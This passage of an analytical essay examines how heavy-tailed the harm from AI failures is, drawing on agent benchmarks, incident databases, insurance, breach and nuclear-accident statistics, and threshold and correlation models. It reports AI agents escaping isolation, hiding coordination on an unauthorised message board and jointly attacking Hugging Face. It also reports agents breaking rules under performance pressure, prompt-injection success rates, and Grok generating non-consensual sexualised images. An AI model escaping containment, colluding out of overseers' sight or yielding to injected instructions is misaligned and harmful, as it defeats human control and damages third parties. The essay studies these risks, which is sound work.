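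Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models as agents on ordinary tasks, without an attacker. They used 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks, and ran each one five times. A language model looked for broken rules, such as a wrong refund or a change to a booking without permission, and rated each violation as low, medium or high in severity. These ratings count as 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The safety score is

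1 − P(violation) × average severity of a violation,

which is 1 minus the mean per-decision harm, measured on a scale that stops at 1. Recent models broke far fewer rules, and most violations were of low or medium severity. In the airline tasks, incorrect charges and refunds were the most common kind.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because they consider violations a "tail phenomenon". They give the example of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1%. But their safety score still averages over severity. The agent in their example would score 0.99, the same as one that commits a low-severity violation in 4% of tasks. Because the score counts the most severe violations only four times as much as the least severe, the results can't show whether severity is heavy-tailed.

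Even such coarse grading is rare. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, reviewed 40 benchmarks and found that only two, ToolEmu and ODCV-Bench, weight failures by severity. They also cite an analysis of 210 safety benchmarks, not limited to agents, in which 79% used pass-or-fail scoring. For its headline result, ODCV-Bench converts its severity scores into a rate by counting a run as misaligned if its median score is at least 3. Li and colleagues recommend that future benchmarks report severity-weighted harm. That would help, but a weighted average would still hide the tail unless the benchmark also published the individual scores.

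### Can errors and tool misuse stand in for moral failures?

Factual errors overlap with moral failures mainly at the top of the severity scale. A wrong date is usually an honest mistake, but inventing a court case and presenting it as real is closer to a lie, and a conscientious adviser would have admitted not knowing. In the human check of Wang's scores, none of the mildest errors were fabrications, compared with 39% of those above 2. Part of this difference comes from the scale itself, which reserves its top two levels for fabrication. A slope fitted to all errors therefore mixes carelessness with something like dishonesty, and is weak evidence of how severity varies within either.

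An agent that follows an attacker's hidden instructions is more like a clerk deceived by a forged letter, who may be negligent, though most of the blame lies with the forger. Rabanser and colleagues explicitly exclude value alignment from their study and use "safety" only for the operational severity of failures. ODCV-Bench comes closest to testing moral failure. It gives agents performance targets in 40 professional scenarios and checks whether they break ethical or legal rules to meet those targets, in some cases without being told to break them.

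A model's resistance to hidden instructions does not seem to predict whether it obeys such rules under pressure, so tool misuse may not work even as a proxy. Li and colleagues tested 12 models on four benchmarks and found no agreement between the rankings. The correlation between AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench was −0.53, though not significant after a correction for multiple tests. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest misconduct rate on ODCV-Bench (12%) but gave in to every attack on AgentDojo.

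The AgentDojo figures may be wrong. Li and colleagues report that every attack on GPT-5.4 succeeded, while Owiredu-Ashley found that none did in 25 undefended episodes from one part of the same benchmark. Different attacks or set-ups might explain some of the gap. Li and colleagues may also have reversed the scale, because they calculate the success rate as 1 minus the benchmark's "security" figure. If that figure already measured successful attacks, the correlation with ODCV-Bench would be +0.53 instead of −0.53. The comparison can't show that the two kinds of failure are unrelated until someone explains the discrepancy. InjecAgent, one of the other benchmarks, also adds little evidence, because 10 of the 12 models scored zero on it.

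Errors and tool misuse can therefore stand in for moral failures only to show that a failure rate leaves out severity. They can't be used to estimate the tail index for moral failures, because the harm from a moral failure depends largely on how many people it reaches and how much they stand to lose, and these tests hardly vary either. An agent that deceives a million customers could receive the same grade on every scale described here as one that deceives a single customer with the same text and actions.

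## What do records of real harm show?

Public records of AI incidents show that some failures are far worse than others, but they are too coarse and selective for estimating a tail index. Insurers have no claims history that could be used instead. Researchers have better records of data breaches, bank losses and nuclear accidents. Severity appears to be heavy-tailed in these areas, although researchers still disagree about which distribution fits and whether the mean is finite.

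### The AI Incident Database and the MIT tracker

The AI Incident Database collects reports, mostly from the press, of alleged harms and near-harms involving AI. In March 2026 it held 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents, about four per incident, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). By the end of July, its incident numbers had reached 1618 (AI Incident Database, 2026). The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to sort these incidents by cause, type of risk and severity. It has classified 1,600 of them, according to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*

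Many of the incidents are not moral failures by an AI system. In *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026) report 1,498 incidents in the tracker as of 10 June 2026. The largest group, "malicious actors", accounts for 567 and includes people who use AI to commit fraud. System failures and limitations account for 314, or about a fifth, discrimination and toxicity for 243, and misinformation for 196.

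The tracker grades each incident on ten kinds of harm, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Before June 2025 the scale ran from 0 to 10, and the developer regraded every incident after the change (AI Incident Tracker, 2025). The 272 experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues used a five-level scale with the same origins, for which MIT FutureTech published detailed criteria. The tracker's thresholds may differ slightly from those criteria. The table gives three of the ten kinds of harm.

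| Level | Physical harm | Direct financial loss | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None, or a contained breach of basic data |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Identifiable data on up to 1,000 people |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Identifiable data on up to 1 million people |
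| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | From a breach affecting over 1 million people to a society-wide collapse of privacy |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to $10 trillion or more | A total surveillance state, or global loss of privacy |

No level covers losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. This gap matters in practice, because *Underwriting the Agent Economy* puts American losses from the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, caused by a faulty software update, at tens of billions of dollars.

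The tracker shows the number of incidents at each level in interactive charts, and its written notes give only a few figures. Only one incident scores above 1 for direct environmental damage, according to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Severity*. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *High Severity Multiple Categories* reports that the number of incidents with moderate or high scores for several kinds of harm almost doubled from 2023 to 2024.

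An older set of grades, the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0*, does include counts. Annotators from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), an American research centre, graded about 100 incidents by hand. They rated 46 as negligible, 19 as minor, 12 as moderate, 6 as severe and 16 as unclear. But the grades cover near misses as well as harm, so an incident counts as severe if it killed or gravely injured a small number of people, or almost did. In 44 incidents the annotators couldn't tell whether any harm had occurred.

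### Why these records can't give a tail index

Coarse levels alone would still allow a rough estimate of alpha. Each middle level for financial loss covers a factor of 100, so under a power law the number of incidents above $1 million, divided by the number above $100 million, should be about 100^alpha. Suppose 500 incidents exceed $1 million and 4 of them exceed $100 million. The ratio is 125, so alpha is 1.05 and the mean is finite. If the grader puts 5 of the other 496 incidents one level too high, the estimate drops to 0.87, which implies an infinite mean. Counts at two or three levels also can't distinguish a power-law tail from a lognormal one.

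Grading errors of this size are likely. In *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, Mylius (2025) estimated from spot-checks that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating 1 or 2 points away from a human's, when the tracker still used the longer scale. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently graded 10 incidents. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Several language models agreed with the experts' final consensus at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other, but that is a low standard. Ten incidents also can't show how well people or models grade the rare catastrophic ones.

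Combining different kinds of harm is also a problem. The MIT AI Risk Initiative offers a chart that sorts incidents by their highest rating for any kind of harm, but Mylius explicitly doesn't claim that a given rating is equally bad for every kind. A tail fitted to the highest ratings would therefore mix deaths, dollars and stolen records that may not be comparable.

Giudici and colleagues measure how concentrated the ratings are without assigning numerical distances to the levels. They use versions of the Gini index, a common measure of inequality. Ratings for environmental harm are among the most concentrated, but nearly every incident has the lowest rating for direct environmental damage. The high concentration therefore presumably means that the incidents are bunched at one level, not that the harm has a heavy tail, with a few incidents doing most of it. An ordinary Gini index computed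 on those ratings would be close to zero.

Press coverage also distorts the apparent tail. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) says that databases built from news reports over-represent sudden, dramatic events reported in English and under-represent diffuse or chronic harm. If harm follows a power law with tail index alpha, and the chance that an event gets reported grows like its severity to the power gamma, the reported events have a tail index of alpha − gamma. For example, if a harm ten times as large is twice as likely to reach the database, gamma is about 0.3. A true alpha of 1.5 would then look like 1.2, and mean severity would appear to be 6 times the minimum instead of 3.

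The distortion disappears above the size at which every event gets reported, so an analyst could in principle use only incidents above that size, though few would remain. Leaving out chronic harms may bias the estimate the other way. An algorithm that slightly underpays millions of people could do more total harm than a dramatic accident and never be recorded as an incident.

It is also unclear what counts as one incident. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) merges three databases into 1,901 incidents. Two of the databases curate incidents directly, while the third, run by the OECD, clusters news reports. An entry may also describe one victim or many thousands. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged an American user's suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They found 2 entries for 2024, with one case each, and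 12 for 2025, which they estimate cover between 10,014 and 110,025 cases.

The number of entries therefore rose sixfold, while the number of cases rose at least 5,000-fold. Six of the 2025 entries concern individual people and three report safety tests. The other three contain nearly all the cases, and each combines material from sources such as an OpenAI statement about its users. A tail fitted to the number of cases per entry would largely reflect how editors group events into entries.

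Even a perfect severity distribution wouldn't give the mean harm per decision, because calculating the mean also requires a count of all decisions, including the harmless ones. Mengesha and colleagues note that we rarely know how many decisions are automated or how many conversations take place. A rising number of incidents could reflect more dangerous systems, wider use or more press attention. Financial costs are often missing too, and the CSET records include them only if someone has reported them.

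*Underwriting the Agent Economy* tries to adjust incident counts for growth in usage. Its index of incidents involving advanced AI roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while its usage index grew about 4.5-fold a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over that period. The report calls the data too noisy, and the period they cover too short, for strong conclusions. Even if the 80% drop is real, average harm per unit of use would still have risen if the mean severity of an incident grew more than fivefold.

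### What insurers use instead of claims

Insurance claims would solve several of these problems, because they put a dollar figure on each loss and insurers know how many policies they sold. But *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) states that no history of closed claims for AI agents exists yet. One reason is that losses caused by agents often fall under policies written for other risks. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that in March 2026 over 90% of insurers' exposure to agents was in policies that neither mention AI nor charge for it.

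Xu and colleagues replace claims with a mixture of real and invented data. They simulate 25,000 episodes of agent work and use records of 1,000 real coding tasks. They check the kinds of loss against 10,037 incidents from a public cybersecurity database and take the scale of the dollar amounts from 31 public cases. A formula then estimates the insurer's expected loss from each episode:

L = p × v × (1 − ρ) × E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)].

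Here p is the chance of a loss, v is a factor for how clearly the agent caused it, ρ is the share the customer keeps, S is severity, D is the deductible and C is the policy's limit. Experts reviewed the estimates for 300 episodes and left 295 unchanged. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this supports the way they label losses but not their estimates of the losses' size. Their reported 72% cut in CVaR, from stopping or reviewing risky actions in the coding tasks, also depends on assumed severities, so it can't show what the worst real losses would be.

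The limit C will also hide part of the tail once claims exist. Suppose harm follows a Pareto distribution with a minimum of $10,000 and an alpha of 1, so its mean is infinite. With a limit of $1 million and no deductible, the insurer would pay only about $56,000 per claim on average, and no recorded payment would exceed $1 million. An insurer can therefore have a stable, profitable business while most of the harm falls on people who aren't compensated. Estimating the tail would require insurers to record the full loss as well as the payment.

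*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, whose lead author works for an AI insurance company, recommends using test scores as "quasi-actuarial data", along with usage records and details of a system's safeguards. Test scores may help an insurer estimate how often an agent fails, but they are much less useful for estimating severity, which most tests don't grade.

The report's best argument for collecting claims comes from anaesthesia. Beginning in the 1970s and 1980s, American anaesthetists and malpractice insurers pooled confidential claims and used them to improve practice. The share of claims involving death or permanent brain damage fell from 56% in the 1970s to 32% by the 1990s. A similar record for AI could help prevent severe failures long before it contained enough of them to estimate the tail of the harm distribution.

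### A small test with concentrated failures

Controlled tests have an advantage over incident databases because the tester knows how many runs went well. In the UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 test of 122 agent runs, the agents took 19 unauthorised actions. All of these occurred in 10 runs, and one model took 17 of the 19.

An unsanctioned action occurred in 8% of runs, with a 95% interval of roughly 4% to 14% if the runs were independent. Counting runs is better here than counting actions, because actions in the same run may share a cause. A customer who planned to use one model would learn little about it from the average across models.

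The test is evidence that failures cluster by run and by model, but this clustering concerns how often actions occurred, not how much harm each did. One model can account for nearly all the failures even if every failure is equally mild, so the test provides no estimate of the tail of the severity distribution.

### What experts believe about catastrophes

When records are missing, researchers can ask experts. Saeri and colleagues asked their panel to divide 100 points among the five severity levels for each of 24 risks, to show how likely each level was between 2025 and 2030. The experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if organisations and governments took no extra measures. The highest average was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities.

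Saeri and colleagues note in a footnote that these figures are opinions. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the probability of at least one catastrophe in five years would be 85%. This calculation shows how high a risk the answers imply when taken literally, but it isn't a forecast, because the risks overlap.

The question format may also have raised the probabilities experts gave to catastrophe. People who divide points among categories tend to give some to every category. An expert who knew nothing and split the points evenly among the five levels of harm would assign 20% to catastrophe, close to the panel's highest average. Experts also had to use the highest level reached by any of the ten kinds of harm, so a loss of $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophe. The survey is good evidence that many specialists take extreme outcomes seriously, but it can't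 be used to estimate a tail index because it recorded beliefs about broad levels of harm rather than observations of harm.

### Data breaches and cyber losses

A natural measure of a data breach's size is the number of personal records exposed. In *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, Maillart and Sornette (2010) studied breaches between 2000 and 2008 and found that their sizes had a power-law tail with an index of 0.7 ± 0.1, which implies an infinite mean.

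Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016) reached a different result in *Hype and Heavy Tails*. They analysed a decade of American data breaches collected by the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a consumer organisation, and found that the breach sizes fit a lognormal distribution, which has a finite mean. They also found no increase in the size or frequency of breaches over the decade, and attributed the apparent increase to the occasional huge breaches that a heavy-tailed distribution produces even without a trend.

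Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2016), in *The extreme risk of personal data breaches and the erosion of privacy*, looked only at large breaches and found that the tail grew heavier, with the index of a fitted Pareto distribution with an upper limit falling from 0.57 in 2007 to 0.37 in 2015. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because a lognormal fitted to all breaches mostly describes the common small ones, while a Pareto fitted above a high threshold describes only the largest.

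The upper limit turned out to be too low. Wheatley and colleagues put the largest possible breach at about 200 million records and expected this to grow by half within five years. Later in 2016, Yahoo disclosed one breach of 500 million accounts and another of 1 billion, a figure it raised to 3 billion the following year. With an index below 1, an error of this size in the maximum would also make the estimated mean far too low.

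The number of records exposed is only a proxy for harm. If the cost of a breach grew in proportion to the number of records, cost would have the same tail index of 0.7. If it grew with the square root of that number, the index would be 1.4 and the mean cost would be finite. In *What are the actual costs of cyber risk events?*, Eling and Wirfs (2019) avoided having to convert records to costs by using monetary cyber losses from a database of operational losses. They used the threshold method from extreme-value theory to model extreme losses separately from what they call the "cyber risks of daily life".

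### Operational losses at banks

Banks call a loss operational if it comes from fraud, mistakes, failed systems or legal penalties, as opposed to bad loans or falling markets. Operational losses are therefore a closer comparison for AI decisions than most financial losses are. Regulators have required banks to record them, and Moscadelli (2004), of the Bank of Italy, analysed about 47,000 from 89 banks in *The Modelling of Operational Risk*. He fitted generalised Pareto distributions to the largest losses in eight lines of business. The shape parameter xi ranged from 0.85 in asset management to 1.39 in commercial banking. It exceeded 1 in six of the eight lines, which, taken literally, means that the expected loss in those six was infinite.

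Nešlehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin (2006) examined this result in *Infinite-mean models and the LDA for operational risk*. If the mean is infinite, a single loss can dominate a bank's total, and combining lines of business can raise VaR instead of lowering it. But they caution that a fitted xi above 1 may mislead when the data mix several kinds of loss or contain a few observations from a different source. For example, a bank's records might combine thousands of small card frauds with one enormous legal settlement, and a curve fitted to all of them would describe neither the frauds nor the settlement.

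In *A Tale of Tails* (2006), Dutta and Perry of the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston argued that a model of bank losses should fit the data and produce a believable capital requirement. Some of the extreme-value models they tested fitted American banks' losses well but implied implausibly high requirements. Dutta and Perry preferred the g-and-h distribution, which adjusts the skew and tail weight of a normal distribution.

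Their criterion is reasonable for a bank deciding how much capital to hold, but it is weak evidence about the tail. An implausible capital figure may mean that the fit is wrong or that the bank can't cover its worst possible loss. International regulators later required banks to calculate this capital with a standard formula instead of their own models. Tens of thousands of losses in a common currency had not been enough to determine the shape of the tail.

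### Nuclear accidents

Nuclear power has far fewer recorded losses, but its exposure is much better measured because we know how many reactors have run and for how long. In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2017) compiled the costs of 175 incidents and accidents. They estimated that events costing more than $20 million now happen about 0.003 times per reactor per year, or just over once a year worldwide. The rate had fallen since the 1970s.

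After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the median cost of a nuclear accident fell by a factor of about 3.5, but the tail became extremely heavy, with a Pareto index between 0.5 and 0.6. The two costliest events, Chernobyl and Fukushima, cost nearly five times as much as the other 173 together. This is the closest real example of the problem with systems A and B. An inspector who looked only at the frequency of accidents or the median cost would have seen steady improvement, even though two events accounted for most of the total cost.

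Wheatley and colleagues go further and argue that the largest accidents are dragon-kings. The lopsided costs alone don't require that explanation, just as the size of Paris doesn't. In a Pareto distribution with an index of 0.55, the two largest values together are at least five times the sum of all the others in more than a third of samples. The physical mechanism is better evidence, since a reactor that loses cooling can pass a point where damage causes further damage.

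The estimate also depends on how one prices a disaster that contaminates land and displaces towns. The International Nuclear Event Scale rates accidents without pricing them, but its highest rating is 7. Wheatley and colleagues calculate that Fukushima would need a rating between 10 and 11 to match its cost. The five-level AI scale is also capped, so it can understate the largest harms in the same way.

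*Underwriting the Agent Economy* presents nuclear insurance as a success, with prices that were remarkably accurate by the 1970s despite very little data. Prices can be accurate even when harm is heavy-tailed, because policies have limits and an insurer can price its own share of an accident without knowing the full cost.

### How far the comparison goes

AI systems share some of the features that make losses heavy-tailed in these fields. A database can hold the records of one person or of a billion, so the same security flaw can do very different amounts of damage. An AI system likewise might serve one small office or a large part of an industry. Many AI systems also run on the same networks and handle the same data as ordinary software, so some of their failures will be data breaches or bank losses. The existing distributions are a sensible starting point for those failures.

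The comparison is weaker for other decisions. A chatbot's bad medical advice usually reaches one patient at a time, and the harm to that patient is limited. The total harm could still be enormous if the same advice reached millions, but its distribution would depend on how often the chatbot repeats the answer and how soon someone notices. Data on breach sizes and reactor costs don't measure either factor.

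AI models also change faster than nuclear reactors. Nuclear engineers could study decades of experience with similar reactors, and even there the distribution of losses changed after a single accident. Developers may replace an AI model within months, so pooling losses from several generations would produce the kind of mixed data that Nešlehová and colleagues warned about in banking.

The records in these fields include losses that were nobody's fault and leave out wrongs with no measured loss, such as lying to a patient or denying someone a fair hearing, so they don't measure moral failure. The comparison can support assuming that financial and physical losses from AI may have a tail index near or below 1, but it gives no basis for assigning an index to other kinds of wrongs.

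## What could make one AI failure far worse than the rest?

One AI failure can become far worse than the rest in at least four ways. Several aggravating factors may coincide, which tends to produce a lognormal tail. The harm may grow until someone stops it, which can produce a power law. The system may cross a threshold beyond which it behaves differently, or one flaw may act in thousands of conversations at once. In these last two cases, the tail depends on details that are hard to measure. Only shared flaws have clear examples so far: the Grok image episode of early 2026 and the attack on Hugging Face that July.

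### Several factors multiplied together

Suppose severity is the product of how badly each victim suffers, how much of the damage is irreversible and how many people it reaches. The logarithm of severity is then the sum of the logarithms of these three factors. By the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent terms of similar size approaches a normal distribution, so a product of many such factors approaches a lognormal. Three factors are too few to guarantee a good fit, but if they are independent and each is lognormal, their product is exactly lognormal.

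Suppose the natural logarithm of each of the three factors has a standard deviation of 1.15, so that each factor is between a third and three times its median about two thirds of the time. If the factors are independent, the logarithm of severity has a standard deviation of 1.15 × √3, or about 2. The worst 1% of failures then cause about 37% of all harm, compared with 12% if only one factor varied.

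The factors may also rise together. An agent with access to a national payment system can reach more people than one that manages a single calendar, and can also do each of them more damage. If the logarithms of each pair of factors have a correlation of 0.5, the worst 1% of failures do about 69% of the harm, and the mean harm is about 53 times the median instead of 7 times. Bankers use the term wrong-way risk for a similar problem, in which a borrower owes most just as default becomes likely. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) includes wrong-way risk in its simulations of AI agents.

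This mechanism is still only a model for AI failures. The lognormal that Edwards and colleagues fitted to data breaches is compatible with it, but other processes can produce similar data. To test the mechanism, researchers would have to record the factors separately for a large set of incidents. They might also find that one factor, such as the number of people reached, has a power-law tail, in which case the product would have one too.

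### Harm that grows until someone stops it

Suppose a failure starts with 1 unit of harm and grows at rate g, so that it has done e^(gt) units after t hours. People detect and stop it at a constant rate λ, so the chance that it is still running after t hours is e^(−λt). The harm exceeds h only if the failure runs for longer than ln(h)/g hours, which gives

P(H > h) = e^(−λ × ln(h)/g) = h^(−λ/g).

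The harm follows a Pareto distribution with a tail index of λ/g. If the harm doubles every hour, g is ln 2, or about 0.69, per hour. The table shows how much the detection time matters at that growth rate. The last two columns assume that harm can't exceed 1 million units.

| Mean time to detection | Tail index | Median harm | Mean harm, no ceiling | Mean harm with ceiling | Chance of reaching ceiling |
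|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 2.89 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | practically nil |
| 1 hour | 1.44 | 1.6 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 1 in 450 million |
| 2 hours | 0.72 | 2.6 | infinite | 166 | 1 in 21,000 |
| 4 hours | 0.36 | 6.8 | infinite | 10,700 | 1 in 146 |

The mean is finite only if detection takes less than 1.44 doubling times on average. Slowing detection from one hour to two raises the median by only one unit but makes the mean infinite unless harm has a ceiling. In the two-hour row, raising the ceiling to 1 billion units would increase the mean from 166 to about 1,150.

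The power law depends on exponential growth. If harm accumulates at a steady rate instead, the same detection process gives an exponential distribution, which has a light tail. But the total harm can still have a heavy tail if some flaws are much harder to detect than others. If detection rates vary between flaws according to an exponential distribution with mean m, the chance that a random flaw is still active after t hours is 1/(1 + mt), which has a power-law tail with an index of 1.

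A real delay can also continue long after someone notices a problem. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolation and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of its teams had seen agents using an unauthorised message board in late May, but the leaders who responded to a related outage in early July didn't know about the board. Their repairs unintentionally erased it, and by 8 July the agents had built another.

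The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July and began containment the next day. By then, Hugging Face had already found and publicly disclosed the intrusion. The λ in the formula should therefore measure how fast people permanently end a failure, rather than how fast someone first notices a sign of it.

The dates don't show whether the harm grew exponentially, and a single incident can't establish a distribution of delays. Although the delay was observed, the power law it might produce is so far only a modelling result.

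### Crossing a threshold

A small change in a system's circumstances can cause a sudden change in its behaviour, as when one more passenger capsizes a boat. In *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, Perrier (2025) argues that such thresholds can give harm a Pareto tail. The paper is purely theoretical. Its model has a control parameter, which might represent computing power or the intensity of attacks on the system. The system does no harm until this parameter crosses a threshold, when the system jumps to a new state and causes harm that increases with the size of that state.

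The theorem states that for large y

P(Y > y) = P(c ≥ c* + η(y)),

where the offset η(y) shrinks to zero as y grows. It adds that Y has a "Pareto-like" tail if the new state follows a power of c − c*.

This can't be right as written, because as the offset shrinks to zero, the right-hand side approaches the chance of crossing the threshold at all, which Perrier assumes is positive. The harm would then have to be infinite every time the system crossed. Perrier allows the new state either to diverge near the threshold or to grow from it, and the two cases give different tails.

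Suppose first that harm diverges near the threshold, like (c − c*)^(−k) for some positive k. Harm then exceeds y when c lands above the threshold by less than y^(−1/k). If c has a roughly constant probability density d just above the threshold,

P(Y > y) ≈ d × y^(−1/k).

This is a Pareto tail with index 1/k, and it doesn't depend on the rest of c's distribution. (Perrier equates this exponent with the shape parameter xi, but xi is its reciprocal, k.) If k is 1 or more, the mean harm is infinite. But the worst harm occurs when the system barely crosses the threshold, and going further does less harm, which would be strange if c were computing power or the intensity of attacks.

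In Perrier's own example, by contrast, the system settles at a minimum of x³ − cx, which lies at x = √(c/3) when c is positive. The threshold c* is zero, so the new state grows with the square root of c − c*. Just above the threshold the state is close to zero, so there is no jump. If harm is proportional to the state, it exceeds y only when c − c* exceeds some multiple of y². This offset therefore grows with y, as a later equation in the paper also implies, and the tail of c determines the tail of harm.

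| Distribution of c above the threshold | Harm grows like √(c − c*) | Harm diverges like 1/√(c − c*) |
|---|---|---|
| Limited range | Harm has a maximum | Power law, index 2 |
| Exponential | Lighter than exponential | Power law, index 2 |
| Power law, index 1.5 | Power law, index 3 | Power law, index 2 |

Perrier acknowledges that harm may have an exponential or a polynomial tail when c has no upper limit, then chooses a generalised Pareto distribution. In the square-root case, a heavy tail therefore comes from an assumption about the control parameter. The threshold makes the tail lighter by doubling the index from 1.5 to 3.

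Cascades are a more plausible source of divergence. If each affected agent affects R others on average, and R is below 1, one initial fault affects 1/(1 − R) agents on average. That is 10 agents when R is 0.9 and 1,000 when R is 0.999. If R varied between faults, with a constant probability density over values just below 1, the expected cascade size given R would have a power-law tail with an index of 1. Nagaraj and Lee's model of interacting agents has a contagion threshold of this kind, which depends on how the agents are connected. They describe all their numerical parameters as illustrative.

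A threshold can also be dangerous without producing a power law, because harm could jump from nothing to one very large harm, much like system B's disaster. But Perrier does not specify what the control parameter would be in a real AI system, so this mechanism too has only been modelled.

### One flaw in many conversations

Every copy of an AI model runs on the same weights, the numbers learned in training. If those weights make the model respond badly to some situation, it can do so in every conversation where that situation arises.

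Suppose systems G and H each make 100 million decisions a day. In both systems, an average of 1 decision in 10,000 is harmful, and each harmful decision does 1 unit of harm. G's failures are independent, so it does between 9,700 and 10,300 units of harm on almost every day. H has a single flaw that stays dormant on 9,999 days out of 10,000 and makes every decision harmful on the remaining day, for a total of 100 million units of harm.

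G and H have the same failure rate, severity and mean harm per decision. Their VaR and CVaR per decision are also identical at every level, because a decision picked at random has the same distribution of harm under both. An evaluator can tell them apart only by adding up the harm per day or per event. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure under H, she would need 30,000 days, or about 82 years, rather than the 30,000 decisions given by the rule of three.

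Even a weak correlation between failures greatly reduces how much information a large number of decisions gives about the failure rate. If the failures of any two decisions have a correlation of ρ, then n decisions give about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a ρ of 1%, H's 100 million decisions a day would give about as much information as 100 independent decisions.

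Every disaster in H is the same size, but real flaws presumably differ in how many conversations they affect. If the number of conversations affected has a power-law tail, the harm per event does too, even when the harm in each conversation is light-tailed.

Insurers already worry that AI losses could be correlated. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using mainly what insurers say publicly about their cover. They call dependence on a few foundation models the clearest new limit on what private insurance can cover, because insurance normally relies on losses being largely independent. The study measured insurers' stated positions, so it doesn't show how often correlated losses happen.

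Nagaraj and Lee similarly conclude, using a mathematical argument, that when many agents share a foundation model, adding more agents can't lower the fleet's expected shortfall below a certain level.

### Millions of Grok images, or one episode

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on the social network X, where users could ask it to edit photos. In late December 2025, large numbers of them began asking it to undress women and children in real photos. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. It estimates that at least 1.8 million of these were sexualised images of women, based on two AI models' classification of 525,000 images and manual checks of a selection.

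The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that studies online abuse, counted more broadly. It sampled 20,000 of Grok's images from a slightly longer period, and 12,995 of them were sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children. Extrapolating to all of Grok's images gives about 3 million sexualised images, including 23,000 of children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000, but sampling error alone means the number could be between about 19,000 and 28,000.

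The number of moral failures is less certain. The Center's definition of sexualised images included people in swimwear, and according to SpaceDaily, the Center's report didn't give the number of images made without consent. The users who asked for the images also share the blame. Still, a conscientious photo editor would have refused to digitally undress a stranger, so the non-consensual images fit the definition of a moral failure.

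Counted by image, this failure was very common and usually harmed one person or a few each time, but all the images belonged to a single episode of extraordinary size. For comparison, Conger and colleagues cite one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos of real people, which hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Recording the harm from the same pictures per image would give a much lighter tail than recording it per episode.

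The Grok episode is good evidence that one system can repeat a harmful response on an enormous scale, but not that ordinary tests miss the worst failures. At least 41% of the images Grok posted were sexualised pictures of women, so even a short test with similar requests would very probably have revealed the problem.

### Seven hundred agents, one attack

The attack on Hugging Face is harder to count. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws, with fewer safeguards than in its public products. Cotra, one of the outside investigators, had expected to find a few agents that had escaped separately (*The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, 2026). Instead, the investigators found that about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from one another had communicated, and that about 700 of them had worked together on the attack. Six weeks earlier, Hugging Face's *Security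 incident disclosure* (2026) had described the attacker as a single "autonomous AI agent system".

Of the 1,200 agents, 58% joined the attack, but the agents had a lot in common. One internal research model drove most of the activity, and the agents influenced one another through the message board. They were also stuck on the same kind of task. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board came from those 198. A 95% interval calculated as if the agents were independent trials, about 3 percentage points either way, would therefore mean very little.

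The whole incident is therefore one observation for estimating how often such attacks occur. It shows that failures can be strongly correlated, but not how much of the correlation came from shared weights rather than shared messages or shared tasks.

The known damage was also limited. Hugging Face reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, and found no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets. OpenAI said the incident did not affect its customers' data. Many agents failing doesn't by itself mean a lot of harm, so the case is stronger evidence of correlated failure than of heavy-tailed severity.

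Which unit to count depends on the question. A customer who wants to know how likely a chatbot is to harm her should look at decisions or conversations. An insurer or regulator worried about the largest possible loss should look at events, adding up all the harm from a common cause. Deciding what counts as a common cause takes judgement. Grok's images could count as one event or, if each request is a separate wrong by a different user, as millions. An evaluator should choose the rule before estimating the tail index, because the choice can change the result.

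### What keeps most failures small

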